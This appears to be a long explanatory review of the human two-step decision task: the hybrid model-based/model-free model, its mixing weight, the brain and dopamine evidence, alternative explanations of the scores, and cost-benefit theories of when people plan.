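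When the experimenters fitted the hybrid model to each person separately, the median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.59. The median differed reliably from both 0 and 1. The median λ was 0.57, so people had updated their cached first-stage values from both the final coin and the value of the second-stage option.

A flexible model will usually fit data better than a restricted one, so the experimenters checked whether the extra flexibility was justified. They compared the full hybrid with a purely model-free version, a purely model-based version, and two hybrids with λ fixed at 0 or 1. For the group as a whole, the full hybrid did better than all four. In a further analysis, they allowed different people to use different strategies and estimated that the full hybrid best described 48% of the population and pure model-free learning 18%. They estimated a 92%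 probability that the full hybrid was the most common of the five.

The evidence is much weaker for any one person than for people in general. On a standard test, the hybrid was significantly better than pure planning for 14 of the 17 people, but significantly better than pure model-free learning for only five. The improvement per choice over the model-free version was also tiny. Across roughly 6,800 choices, the hybrid assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 60.8% to the option people chose, against 60.3% for the model-free version. Half of those choices were at the second stage, where the two models work in the same way, which dilutes the difference. Still, the case that people mix the strategies depends on adding up small advantages over many choices.

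The median w of 0.39 also depends heavily on how the model is fitted. For the brain-imaging analysis, the experimenters refitted the same choices, assuming that everyone shared the same learning rates, λ and β and differed only in w. The mean w was then 0.51, although a mean and a median are not strictly comparable. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean w of 0.63 in people with alcohol use disorder. The two experiments differed in far more than their participants, so the higher figure does not show that these people plan more than the healthy volunteers of 2011.

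### Prediction errors in the brain

The study used brain scans to test a common assumption about the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that receives a lot of dopamine. Activity there tends to follow prediction errors, and most researchers had taken these to be the errors of a model-free learner. If a separate model-free system produces the signal, the signal should not reflect the structure of the task, even in people whose choices do.

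Suppose the person in the worked trial chooses A again, reaches the blue pair again and picks the option now worth 0.75. The cached value of A was also 0.75, so reaching the pair produces no model-free prediction error. The planned value of A was only 0.575, so reaching the pair produces a model-based prediction error of +0.175. The experimenters could therefore test whether a signal was purely model-free, because such a signal should not respond to the model-based error.

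In the scans, model-free prediction errors explained part of the activity in the ventral striatum, and the difference between the model-based and model-free errors explained an additional part. People whose choices showed a higher w also tended to have a stronger model-based component in the right ventral striatum. That correlation accounted for about 28% of the variation between people, which is substantial, though with only 17 participants the true figure could be much lower or higher.

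A second analysis used activity at the start of the next trial. On average, this activity rose after a reward, as a model-free account predicts, and did not depend significantly on the last transition. But it depended more on the transition in people with a higher w, consistent with the first analysis.

The paper takes these results as evidence against a separate model-free learner and in favour of a more integrated system. It also acknowledges that the finding is awkward, because a planner in the hybrid model has no use for a reward prediction error about its first choice. The planner works out the value of that choice afresh each time. If the brain does compute such errors, it may use them to store the results of planning for later. That would be compatible with the studies of brain damage in rats, since two systems can exchange information and each still work without the other.

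Brain scans of this kind measure changes in blood oxygen, which reflect several sorts of neural activity, so the model-based part of the signal need not have come from dopamine. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, recorded dopamine activity directly in mice. Their version of the task had two reward ports, and when one was likely to give a reward, the other usually was not. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response when the next trial led to the other port, even though the mouse had no new experience of that port. The prediction errors therefore reflected knowledge of how the ports were related. Yet when the experimenters switched dopamine neurons on or off at the outcome, the mice's later choices did not change. The recordings support the 2011 suspicion that dopamine signals are not purely model-free,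 while the lack of effect on choices casts doubt on the idea that those signals directly cause the repetition that the task measures.

### What the mixing weight means

The model runs both algorithms on every trial and takes a weighted average of their values before each first-stage choice. A w of 0.39 means that the model-based values get 39% of the weight in every one of those choices, not that the person planned 39% of their decisions.

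A model can also treat the percentage as a share of decisions. Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, where people steered a robotic handle through small mazes. Their weight is the probability that one algorithm or the other produced a given movement. If the person in the worked trial planned on a random 39% of occasions and used cached values on the rest, the chance of repeating A would be 0.39 × 38% + 0.61 × 78%, or about 62%, compared with 64% from averaging the values. An experimenter would need a great many trials to distinguish the two models, and the usual analysis doesn't compare them.

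Zhu and colleagues also let the weight change from one movement to the next. People relied more on cached values in places they had visited often and as they gained experience of a maze. The standard model for the two-step task assumes a constant w, so a person who began by repeating rewarded choices and later worked out how to plan would be assigned a single intermediate w.

The estimate of w also depends on the rest of the model. With λ at 0.57 instead of 1, the coin in the worked trial would raise the cached value of A only to about 0.64, and the break-even w would fall from 0.71 to 0.59. With λ at 0, the cached value of A would not change, and any w above zero would favour a switch. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified hybrid with no eligibility trace and no stickiness. This is reasonable for a baseline,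 but its w is not interchangeable with one from the 2011 model.

Estimates of w contain error even when the model is right. In the alcohol study, the researchers simulated people with known weights and estimated those weights from the simulated choices. The true and estimated values correlated at 0.82, which is good enough for comparing groups, but estimates for individuals could still be quite wrong. The test also included only simulated people who use the hybrid model. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, warn that real people may use other strategies, such as staying after a win and switching after a loss. The fitting procedure will still give these people a w between 0 and 1.

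A high repetition score is weak evidence of habit. The score measures how strongly the latest result affects the next choice, and a person with a long-standing habit might barely react to one result. Their habit would show up mainly in the constant b₀, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of what happened.

w also doesn't show how much a person wants reward. In both halves of the model, the experimenter enters a coin as 1 and a zero as 0. A participant who cares about the money, one who enjoys guessing right and one who is trying to please the experimenter could all make the same sequence of choices and would then get the same w.

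## Other explanations of the two scores

Someone can have a positive repetition score without any cached values, and a positive planning score without planning. Researchers noticed most of the other explanations only after the two-step task had become popular. They found some by simulating artificial choosers, and others because participants did things that neither strategy predicts. More of the doubts are about the repetition score, since a reward can lead someone to repeat a choice for many reasons.

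### Planning with a wrong model

People who look partly model-free may be planning from a mistaken idea of how the task works, as Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they came to this view by accident. They had designed a two-step task to study habits and found negative effects of reward that neither strategy could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story, an idea they took from a version for children.

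In one story, the participant is a musician who picks a magic carpet, flies to a blue or a pink mountain and plays the flute to one of two genies there, hoping for a gold coin. The genies' interest in music changes over time. The other story is about spaceships. Both stories keep the transition odds and payoffs of the 2011 task and give a physical reason for the rare transitions.

The 45 people who played either version planned far more than usual. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in a conference poster with the same title as their later account, report a median w of 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships. The median was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication by Kool and colleagues with 206 people. The regression's planning score was about six times as large as in that replication. The experiments used different volunteers, so the instructions may not account for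 all of this large difference.

The researchers also simulated planners with wrong models of the task. One treated a particular first-stage character as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned more from outcomes after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they regarded rare transitions as flukes. Neither used cached values for its first choice, but the standard hybrid model classified both as mixtures of the two strategies.

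The numbers from the worked trial show how this can happen. Every option starts at 0.5 and β is 5. The planner that discounts flukes chooses A, makes a common transition and gets a coin, so it raises the pink option's value to 0.9. Its preference for A is now 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16, and its chance of repeating A is 69%. If the coin had followed a rare transition, the planner would have raised the blue option's value only to 0.6. Its preference for A would then be 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.04, and its chance of repeating A would be 45%. Without a coin, its chance of repeating A is 50% after either transition.

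On average, a coin raises this planner's chance of repeating from 50% to 57%. For a planner with a learning rate of 0.5 throughout, the first coin would raise that chance by 12 percentage points and the second would lower it by 12, so its repetition score would be zero. Both planners have a planning score of about 24 points, so the misconception adds a repetition effect but barely changes the planning score.

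The spaceship version provides some evidence about whether real participants made mistakes like this, because it used different first-stage pictures that had the same meaning. If a coin strengthens the value of the picture a person chose, it should have less effect when a different picture appears on the next trial. The effect was about the same, and the researchers conclude that the little repetition that remained came from a wrong model. But a person could also attach a cached value to a picture's meaning, in which case changing the picture would make no difference.

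*Active inference and the two-step task* (2022) reanalysed the carpet and spaceship data alongside other datasets and confirmed the pattern. It also tested a rival to the hybrid model, based on the theory that people choose partly to reduce their uncertainty. The rival did significantly better only for the two datasets with story instructions, so which model best describes people's choices may depend on what the experimenters told them.

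A team in Madrid repeated the carpet task with the same instructions but had less success. It preregistered its analysis and tested 59 students, more than twice as many as in the original carpet group. The students looked like ordinary hybrids, with a significantly lower w than the original group. Excluding the few who had failed a question about the rules made no meaningful difference. Their planning score was clearly lower, but a coin did not increase repetition significantly more than it had in the original group. The replication therefore shows that a good story does not reliably turn people into near-pure planners, but it provides less evidence on whether the remaining repetition is model-free.

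The Madrid team gave another 59 students a version in which each option stayed in the same place, so choosing it always meant pressing the same key. These students had somewhat higher repetition scores, as one would expect if part of the score comes from a link between a picture and a movement. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test for an increase, and w barely changed.

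In 2023 the Zurich group behind the story instructions extended its argument to brain data. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* had found a mixture of model-based and model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum. The Zurich researchers argued that flaws in earlier analyses had probably produced this mixture, and found no evidence of model-free errors there when they used methods they considered more appropriate. They also found that better instructions reduced mental effort while increasing correct planning. This does not fit easily with the common view that people fall back on cached values because planning is hard work, since confusion may take more effort than planning in this task.

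### Learning the task without instructions

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) at first told participants nothing about how the task worked. Participants chose between an upper and a lower circle, and a circle on the left or the right then lit up. Each first choice led to one side 80% of the time and to the other 20%. At the second stage, participants could only select the lit circle. For long stretches one side gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then these probabilities changed. Everyone completed four sessions of 300 trials in a day.

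In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers strongly tended to repeat choices that had paid off, and the transition had no detectable effect on this. By the third session the group's planning score had risen, but a statistical test detected planning in only 10 of the 67. The experimenters then explained the task's structure to 41 of the other 57. In the fourth session, 21 of those 41 were planning, compared with one of the 16 who had not heard the explanation.

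Rushing alone did not explain why people failed to plan. When the experimenters made another 20 volunteers wait one second before each response, only three were planning by the third session. Explaining the task did not always help either. In a version where the transition odds reversed from time to time, most people who heard the explanation still did not learn to plan.

The researchers also tested the wrong-model account. They fitted three kinds of planner with incorrect beliefs to the choices people made before the explanation, and all three did worse than the standard models. This is evidence against those three misconceptions, though people can misunderstand a task in many other ways. A better reason to doubt the account is that the effect of reward was there from the start of the first session, before people had much of a model of the task.

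A participant might still have believed that the upper circle was paying well at the moment. That belief is a model of what the action leads to, with the second stage left out. It predicts the same choices as a cached value, because the expected payoff and the cached value both rise after a coin and fall after a failure. The difference hardly matters for the experiment. It matters more in an argument about what people are pursuing, because a participant with this belief expects money from the circle, while one who relies on a cached value need not represent any outcome.

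In the first session, people pressed the second key about 115 milliseconds faster after common transitions than after rare ones, although their choices did not yet take the transitions into account. They had learned which circle usually came next well enough to prepare a finger for it, but they did not use this knowledge when choosing.

Hearing the explanation also lowered λ, a parameter of the fitted model that should have nothing to do with planning. It determines how far the final reward directly updates the cached value of the first choice. The researchers suspect that people saw the two sides as more distinct once they knew that the payoffs depended on them. If so, even the model-free half of the fit depends partly on what a person understands.

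### Planned sequences of actions

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed another way a planner could look model-free. People often choose several actions as a unit. Someone tying their shoes decides once to tie them and does not weigh up each loop. In a two-step task, a person could decide at the outset to press left twice, whatever colour appeared in between.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this produces a repetition score. Suppose a person presses left, then left again, passes through a rare transition without paying attention to it, and sees a coin. The original task has only two endings, a coin or no coin, and they look the same whichever route led there, so the person learns only that left-left led to a coin. They plan accordingly and choose left-left again. They have then repeated their first choice after a rewarded rare transition,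 as a model-free learner would.

Choosing the second key press in advance works only if the options stay in the same places. In the 2011 experiment the options swapped sides at random, so no key press chosen in advance could have kept earning rewards. Dezfouli and Balleine's explanation is more convincing for versions with fixed positions, which Morris and Cushman used to favour sequences.

Their first experiment replaced the coin with a payoff from −5 to 5 points and gave each of the four second-stage options its own end screen. Even after running through a sequence without thinking, a planner can tell from that screen which option paid and work out which first choice usually leads to that option. In simulations, planned sequences produced a repetition score with coins but not with points. But the 96 people in the analysis had a clearly positive repetition score with points, and a larger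 planning score. The mean w was 0.44.

The participants seem to have used sequences of key presses as well. When the second stage showed a different pair from the previous trial, people who had just done well and repeated their first key press also tended to repeat the second, and they were faster when they did. Someone deciding one step at a time would have no reason to carry a key press over from one pair to another. Model fitting gave less certain results, with a 60% probability that a model with sequences was the most common in the population and a 40% probability that the model without them was.

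People running a sequence might still have ignored the end screen, in which case the points would not have solved the problem. The second experiment dealt with this by changing the rare transitions so that both first choices led to the same red screen 20% of the time. The payoff there did not depend on which key the person pressed. A planner has no reason to change their first choice after a good or bad result on the red screen, because both choices are equally likely to lead back to it.

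People were still more likely to repeat their first choice after a good payoff on the red screen than after a bad one. But they did not carry over whole sequences from those trials, as they would have if rewards directly strengthened sequences. This time the modelling results agreed, and they overwhelmingly supported a combination in which people plan their sequences and use a mixture of planning and cached values for single actions.

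The experiment also bears on the dispute about wrong models. Afterwards, Morris and Cushman asked people whether they had believed that both first choices were equally likely to lead to the red screen, and that both keys there paid the same. The instructions had stated both rules, but 84 people, about 30% of those who otherwise qualified, answered no to at least one question, and Morris and Cushman excluded them. Hare and Feher da Silva therefore seem to be right that misunderstandings are common. Yet the effect of the red payoff remained in the 197 people who said they had believed both rules. Their answers may not match what they assumed during the task, and a simple policy of staying after a win would produce the same effect as a cached value. Still, this is about the best evidence available that rewards can strengthen a first choice when planning gives no reason to repeat it.

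A reward can also strengthen an option because the person has worked out that the option deserves the credit. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, Moran, Keramati and colleagues studied choices in which people were at first uncertain which lottery they had chosen. Their results supported the theory that people later use a model of the task to resolve this uncertainty, and that this inference guides which cached value the reward changes. The choice on the next trial then comes from a cached value that would have been different without the model.

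### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that a habit stores no value at all. In their account, doing something in a situation makes a person more likely to do it there again, whether or not it brought a reward. This is close to Thorndike's law of exercise. The strength of the habit changes each time the person takes the action:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

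The strengths of the alternatives shrink toward zero in the same way. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the driver's habit of turning left starts at 0, ten evenings of turning left bring it to 0.65 and thirty bring it to 0.96. The formula has no term for reward, so if the driver moves house and then turns left by mistake, the habit still gets slightly stronger, even though the cached value of the turn falls because nobody has lit the fire.

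The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the person did and what the habit predicted. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) describes a computer model that uses such errors. In the model, the habit system learns to copy a goal-directed system, and the dopamine neurons that serve the habit system respond when an action differs from the habitual one. Reward still affects which habits the habit system forms, because the goal-directed system that it copies tends to choose rewarding actions.

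There is now some evidence for such a signal in mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and their colleagues trained mice to respond to different sounds with different movements. Dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum followed action prediction errors. By manipulating this activity, they showed that it strengthens the link between a sound and a repeated action, whatever the value of the result, but cannot by itself teach mice to seek reward. Their simulations and experiments suggest that the mouse first learns what to do from the ordinary reward signal, and the action signal then makes the association stable. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, Stephenson-Jones calls it "a mechanism that we think is responsible for habits".

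The mice were not doing a two-step task, and nobody has shown that the same signal explains people's commutes. But if human habits work like this, they add to b₀, and the repetition score mostly does not measure them. That score could reflect such a habit only indirectly, for instance because an option that a person has chosen many times in a row is often one that has been rewarded frequently.

Other findings count against treating the repetition score as a measure of habit. Gillan and colleagues did not find that people who made more model-free choices in the two-step task were more likely to keep responding for a devalued outcome. Economides and colleagues found in 2015 that extended practice made people plan more, although practice should strengthen a habit. The Madrid researchers reply that random positions prevent habits from forming, and that some people in the practice experiment may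 have needed the extra time to work out the rules. Either way, the score from a standard session is a poor measure of how habitual someone is.

A habit without values would also fit poorly with the idea that people are always estimating reward in some way. Reward may have been essential while the driver was learning the way home, but the remaining habit links a junction to a turn without storing how good the turn was.

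### Cached values that look like planning

A positive planning score can also have causes other than planning. The simplest depends on the reward probabilities. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated model-free learners in a task where the pink options had a fixed 80% chance of reward and the blue ones a fixed 20% chance, and found that the learners had a positive planning score.

This happens because the categories contain different mixes of choices. Even if the learner has tried A and B equally often, 80% of its trials with a common transition and a coin began with A, since A usually leads to the generous pink pair. Only 20% of its trials with a rare transition and a coin began with A. The learner has a higher cached value for A, so it repeats A more often than B. It therefore repeats its choice more often when the coin followed a common transition, although it has no information about transitions.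 Payoffs that change too slowly have the same effect, because one pair stays better long enough for the learner to develop a preference.

Adding two predictors to the regression, one for which first option the person chose and one for which pair they reached, removed the false planning score in the simulations. Akam and colleagues get a similar result by adding a predictor for whether the first choice was the better one at the time. Fitting a full learning model to the choices can also help, though Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating every new version of the task before trusting either method.

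Akam and colleagues found a more stubborn problem. Their "reward-as-cue" learner stores cached values for A and B, but stores them separately for each possible result of the previous trial. It has eight values in all, two for each row of this table:

| Result of the last trial | Choice the learner comes to prefer |
|---|---|
| Coin from the pink pair | A |
| Coin from the blue pair | B |
| No coin from the pink pair | B |
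| No coin from the blue pair | A |

A planner would make the same choices as this learner. After choosing A, making a rare transition to blue and getting a coin, the learner switches to B without working out where B leads. It switches because B has paid well in the past after a coin from blue.

Whether anyone could learn these values depends on the task. Akam and colleagues used a simplified version with one option on each side, 80/20 transitions and payoffs of 80% and 20%. In that version, a coin from pink makes it likely that pink is currently the good side. If we ignore the occasional reversal, the chance of a coin on the next trial is then about 61% for A and 39% for B. A model-free learner could pick up a difference of that size. In the original task, the four options' payoffs are closer together and drift independently, so the last result is a much weaker clue.

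Another of their learners keeps a running estimate of which side is currently better and has a fixed response to each estimate, such as choosing A whenever pink seems better. It models part of the world, but it doesn't need to use the transitions when it chooses, because it has already learned from past rewards which action goes with which estimate. The mice in the experiment by Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton seem to have made similar inferences about the task's hidden state.

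Both of these learners earn more than an ordinary model-free learner, so such rules are worth learning. An animal that practises for weeks has much more opportunity to learn them than a volunteer who has just heard the instructions and will do 200 trials. People may instead arrive at such a rule by planning. Someone could work out that a coin from blue means choosing B, and from then on simply apply the rule.

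Designers of new versions of the task can make planning worthwhile by widening the gap between good and bad options and keeping it stable for longer. But the same changes make it easier to imitate planning with cached values.

### Evidence that people look ahead

Choices alone cannot easily distinguish a person who looks ahead from one who applies a learned rule, but brain activity might. A 2015 brain-imaging experiment tested this in 20 people, using a version of the two-step task whose stages showed pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes. Each category produces a recognisable pattern of activity in the visual parts of the brain, so the experimenters could check whether the pattern for an upcoming picture was already present when a person made the earlier choice.

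People represented what would come later while they made their first choice, and this went together with choices that fitted planning. This favours the view that people reach model-based choices by thinking about future paths when they choose. An alternative is that they update the values of their first choices earlier, when they see a result or during a rest, and then look up the updated values. The reward-as-cue rule also gives people no reason to represent, for example, tools that come later while they choose between two faces.

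However, this result is a correlation in a small group, and people may predict what comes next without using that prediction to choose. The uninstructed volunteers in Lisbon and New York prepared for the likely next key press, but their choices showed no sign that they knew what was coming. A successor representation also predicts future states without any step-by-step search. The scans therefore make it more likely that people with high planning scores look ahead, but they don't show how those people use their predictions to decide.

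A low planning score is harder to interpret than a high one. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, gave the two-step task to 49 people with brain damage and 20 healthy people of similar age. Thirty of the patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Damage there often makes it hard to plan errands and other everyday activities. The task showed little evidence of planning in any group, and no difference between the groups.

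The researchers also had 18 patients and 30 healthy people play 40 games of Four-in-a-Row, a board game like noughts and crosses on a larger grid. The ten patients with ventromedial damage played worse than the other patients and the healthy players. Judging by a model fitted to their moves, they looked fewer moves ahead and were more likely to overlook important features of the board. Nearly all the patients who played had done the two-step task about two years earlier. The healthy players could evidently plan several moves ahead in a game, so healthy people's low scores on the two-step task can't mean that people of their age are unable to plan. Perhaps the people with low scores did not understand the task, or did not think it was worth the effort.

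### Models that start from the data

For most of the explanations so far, a researcher thought of an alternative strategy and then looked for signs of it. Researchers can also train a flexible model to predict people's choices and then examine what it has learned. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar did this in 2025 with very small recurrent neural networks, which carry a few numbers from trial to trial as a memory. In six learning tasks, including two-step tasks, networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than the standard models did.

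A network like this has no separate planner and cache, yet it can predict choices at least as well as a model that has both. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for the two-controller structure. People may still have a separate planner and cache, since one small network may be able to reproduce the combined output of two controllers.

Researchers who use language models to improve theories of choice have stayed closer to the hybrid. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate human choices and searched their internal activity for signs of strategies that the classical models had missed. They used what they found to revise the classical models, including a dual-systems model of two-step choices. The revised models were better at predicting human choices that had not been used to fit them.

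That is good evidence that the standard hybrid leaves something out, but weaker evidence about whether people have two controllers at all. A search that starts from the hybrid and improves it will tend to end with a better hybrid, and Sun and colleagues were not testing whether a quite different model would have done better.

### Which inferences are safe

A positive repetition score reliably shows that the last reward affected the next choice. To conclude that the reward strengthened a cached value, an experimenter needs a design in which planning gives no reason to repeat the choice, as with Morris and Cushman's red screen. The experimenter also needs to check that people believed the rules. In the original task, with ordinary instructions, a positive score could come from a cached value, a wrong model of the task or both. With fixed positions and a coin at the end, it could also come from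 planned sequences.

A positive planning score shows that a person's choices took account of which second-stage pair had paid and which first choice usually led to it. Inferring planning from the score is safest when the chances of reward vary independently around 50% and change fairly quickly, the session is short, and participants know the rules from the beginning. After long training, or when one side is clearly better for many trials in a row, a learned rule is a serious alternative explanation. Even under good conditions, the score cannot distinguish step-by-step search from a successor representation, because both make the same choices when the transition probabilities never change.

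The value of w is the least reliable of these measurements. Two experiments with the same transition odds and payoffs, but different explanations of the rules, gave medians of 0.27 and 0.79. There is good evidence that people plan and reasonable evidence that they also use cached values, but there is no fixed human proportion of the two to cite in an argument about human nature.

Giving everyone the same instructions makes comparisons between groups safer only if the groups understand them equally well. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another understand the rules, and those who understand have a planning score of 20 points while everyone else scores zero. The groups would average 16 and 12 points, and the second would look worse at planning even though its members plan just as well as anyone once they understand the rules. An experimenter could detect this by testing comprehension, or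 by measuring planning before and after an explanation.

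## Do people plan more when planning pays?

The median w in one replication of the two-step task was 0.27, and new instructions produced a w of 0.79 in another group. Some process must therefore determine how much each kind of control influences a choice, and researchers call this process arbitration. According to one optimistic class of theories, called resource-rational, people plan when the extra reward justifies the effort and otherwise rely on cached values. If so, the mixture is itself a form of maximisation, because someone with limited time and attention would earn less overall by planning every choice.

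### Two theories of arbitration

The resource-rational theory compares a gain with a cost. A person should plan if:

reward expected from planning − reward expected from cached values > cost of planning

Suppose planning would earn a person an extra 0.5 points on a trial, but the effort is as unpleasant as losing 1 point. The person should not plan. If the experimenter multiplies all the points by five, the gain rises to 2.5 and planning becomes worthwhile. If planning earns nothing extra, multiplying by five still gives zero, so the person should keep using cached values however high the stakes.

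Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks how much reward planning and habit have each produced in a given task. It then reduces the total for planning to account for the extra time planning takes and the other things a person could have done with the same attention.

In the older theory of Daw and colleagues, the controller with the more certain estimate determines the choice, and effort is not counted separately. Suppose the planner's estimate could be wrong by 0.1 and the cached one by 0.2, so the planner determines the choice. If all the rewards are five times larger, the errors become 0.5 and 1.0, and the planner still has the more certain estimate. Higher stakes should therefore not change which controller is used.

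The two theories make many of the same predictions. Both imply that people should plan in a new task and rely more on cached values once long experience has made those values accurate. A person could also use both rules, since a more accurate estimate usually leads to more reward. Raising the stakes helps to tell the theories apart because it changes the gain from planning without changing the accuracy of either controller.

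### Why planning earns almost nothing in the original task

The two-step task posed a problem for this comparison, because planning more brought practically no extra reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports this result from simulations of choosers whose weight on planning (w) varied from 0 to 1, over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. Akam, Costa and Dayan had already found that a pure planner and a pure model-free learner did equally well when each had its best possible settings.

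Planning can earn people little extra in this task. If the payoff chances are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the best pink option and the best blue option differ by about 13 percentage points on average. With the 70/30 transitions, the right box is therefore worth (0.7 − 0.3) × 13, or about 5 percentage points, more than the wrong one. Over 201 trials, someone who knew every payoff chance would win about five more coins than someone who picked the first box at random, or roughly a pound at 20 pence a coin. Real planners don't know the payoff chances, and using cached values is also better than picking at random, so the actual advantage of planning is even smaller.

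*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* identifies five features of the task that cause this. One is the narrow range of payoffs. Any two options differ by about 17 percentage points on average, and letting the chances of reward range from 0% to 100% would double that difference. Another is that the payoffs drift so slowly that cached values can keep up. In the simulations, planning had its largest advantage when the typical change per trial was four times as large, or eight times as large with the wider range. The advantage shrank when changes were much faster, because what a chooser had learned was soon out of date.

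Rare transitions are a third cause, since they send a planner to the wrong pair 30% of the time. The second-stage choice also makes the first matter less, because each pair has two options and both pairs will often contain a fairly good one. A coin also carries little information, because an option that pays 60% of the time and one that pays 40% will often give the same result on a single try. The planner therefore has poor estimates of what each pair is worth.

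None of these features explains much alone. The researchers simulated all 32 combinations of the original features and their replacements, and changing one feature at a time barely helped. Changing all five made the relationship between w and earnings about 230 times as strong. (The starting figure was close to zero, so the multiple sounds more dramatic than it is.)

### A task in which planning pays

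Each trial of the redesigned task begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet has a single alien, who gives a reward of between −4 and +5 points, and the amounts change quickly.

This task has no rare transitions, so the experimenters identify planning from what participants choose when the pair of ships changes. Suppose a participant flies to the red planet, receives 5 points, and then sees the other pair. A planner knows which of these ships goes to the red planet and picks it. A model-free learner has raised the value only of the ship it took last time, which isn't on the screen.

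About 400 people recruited online played either this task or the original for 125 trials. The median w was 0.48 in the new task and 0.27 in the original. The correlation between w and earnings was 0.55 in the new task and 0.10 in the original, where it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The sums of money were tiny. The line of best fit implies that a pure model-free learner would earn 0.58 points per trial in the new task and a pure planner 1.25. Two points were worth one cent, so the planner would finish about 42 cents ahead, compared with about a quarter of a cent in the original task.

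The tasks differ in more than how much they reward planning, so the greater reward may not be why people planned more. The new task includes losses, which might make people more careful, and its transitions are certain, which makes them easier to understand. The researchers mention both differences as possible explanations. The two weights also come from different kinds of evidence. Someone might easily remember that two ships go to the same planet but struggle to work out what a rare transition means.

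### Raising the stakes

A better test varies the reward within a single task, as Kool, Gershman and Cushman did in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). At the start of each trial, participants learned whether rewards would be worth the normal amount or five times as much. In the redesigned task, the median w of 98 people was 0.65 at normal stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. In the original task, 100 people showed no reliable change. Their median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the upper quartile fell from 0.83 to 0.66.

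Both groups chose the option with the higher estimated value more consistently when more money was involved, so the second group had noticed the stakes, but it showed no reliable increase in planning. This is evidence against a reflex of planning harder whenever a lot is at stake, and it is what we would expect if people weigh the gain from planning against the effort it takes. The theory based on certainty has no obvious way to explain why planning rose with the stakes in the redesigned task.

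The contrast between the two experiments is statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.014), and a small effect in the original task could have gone unnoticed. Higher stakes also don't improve every kind of control. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* describes a task in which people saw a coloured gem and had to decide whether to press a button. Pavlovian biases lead people to act when they might win something and to hold back when they might lose. Raising the stakes fivefold made people slower, but no better at resisting these biases. People may try harder without gaining control over the process causing their mistakes.

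### Making planning harder

If people weigh the gain from planning against the effort, they should also plan less when planning takes more work. Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in four experiments, with about 100 people in each, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018). On easy trials, participants chose one of three spaceships, each flying to a different planet. On hard trials, they chose between two space stations, each leading to a different pair of ships, and then chose a ship. A planner therefore had to look one step further ahead at the start of a hard trial.

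| Experiment | Did planning pay? | Time limit per choice | Mean w, easy trials | Mean w, start of hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 seconds | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 seconds | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 | No | 2 seconds | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | No | 10 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

People consistently planned less at the start of hard trials than at the start of easy ones. By the second choice of a hard trial, with only one step left, w was roughly back to its level on easy trials.

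The second and fourth experiments tested whether people were unable to look two steps ahead or unwilling to. On occasional trials, a diamond worth 200 points appeared on one planet, whereas an ordinary trial gave at most 9 points. In the second experiment, people made the right first choice on 92% of the easy diamond trials and 88% of the hard ones. Even the 54 people who made no mistakes on any diamond trial planned less at the start of ordinary hard trials.

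So these people knew the routes, but on a diamond trial the screen showed them where to go. On an ordinary trial they had to remember the recent rewards from three planets, decide which planet was best, and find the route. Some people may manage each part and still struggle to combine them, so the diamond trials make inability a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

In the last two experiments, the experimenters changed the rewards so that planning earned nothing extra, but w still averaged more than 0.5. This result fits the theory less well, because if planning takes any effort at all, people who weigh that effort against the benefit shouldn't plan. People did plan less in the fourth experiment than in the second, as the theory predicts.

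### A second task to remember

In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues occupied people's working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. On some trials of the two-step task, participants also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and printed size, and say at the end of the trial which side the larger value, or the larger print, had been on. The researchers found that people relied more on model-free control on these trials. According to a later review by Kool and colleagues, planning almost disappeared.

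This is good evidence that planning uses working memory, but weaker evidence that people decide whether planning is worthwhile. A person who is holding numbers in memory may have no capacity left to plan, however large the reward.

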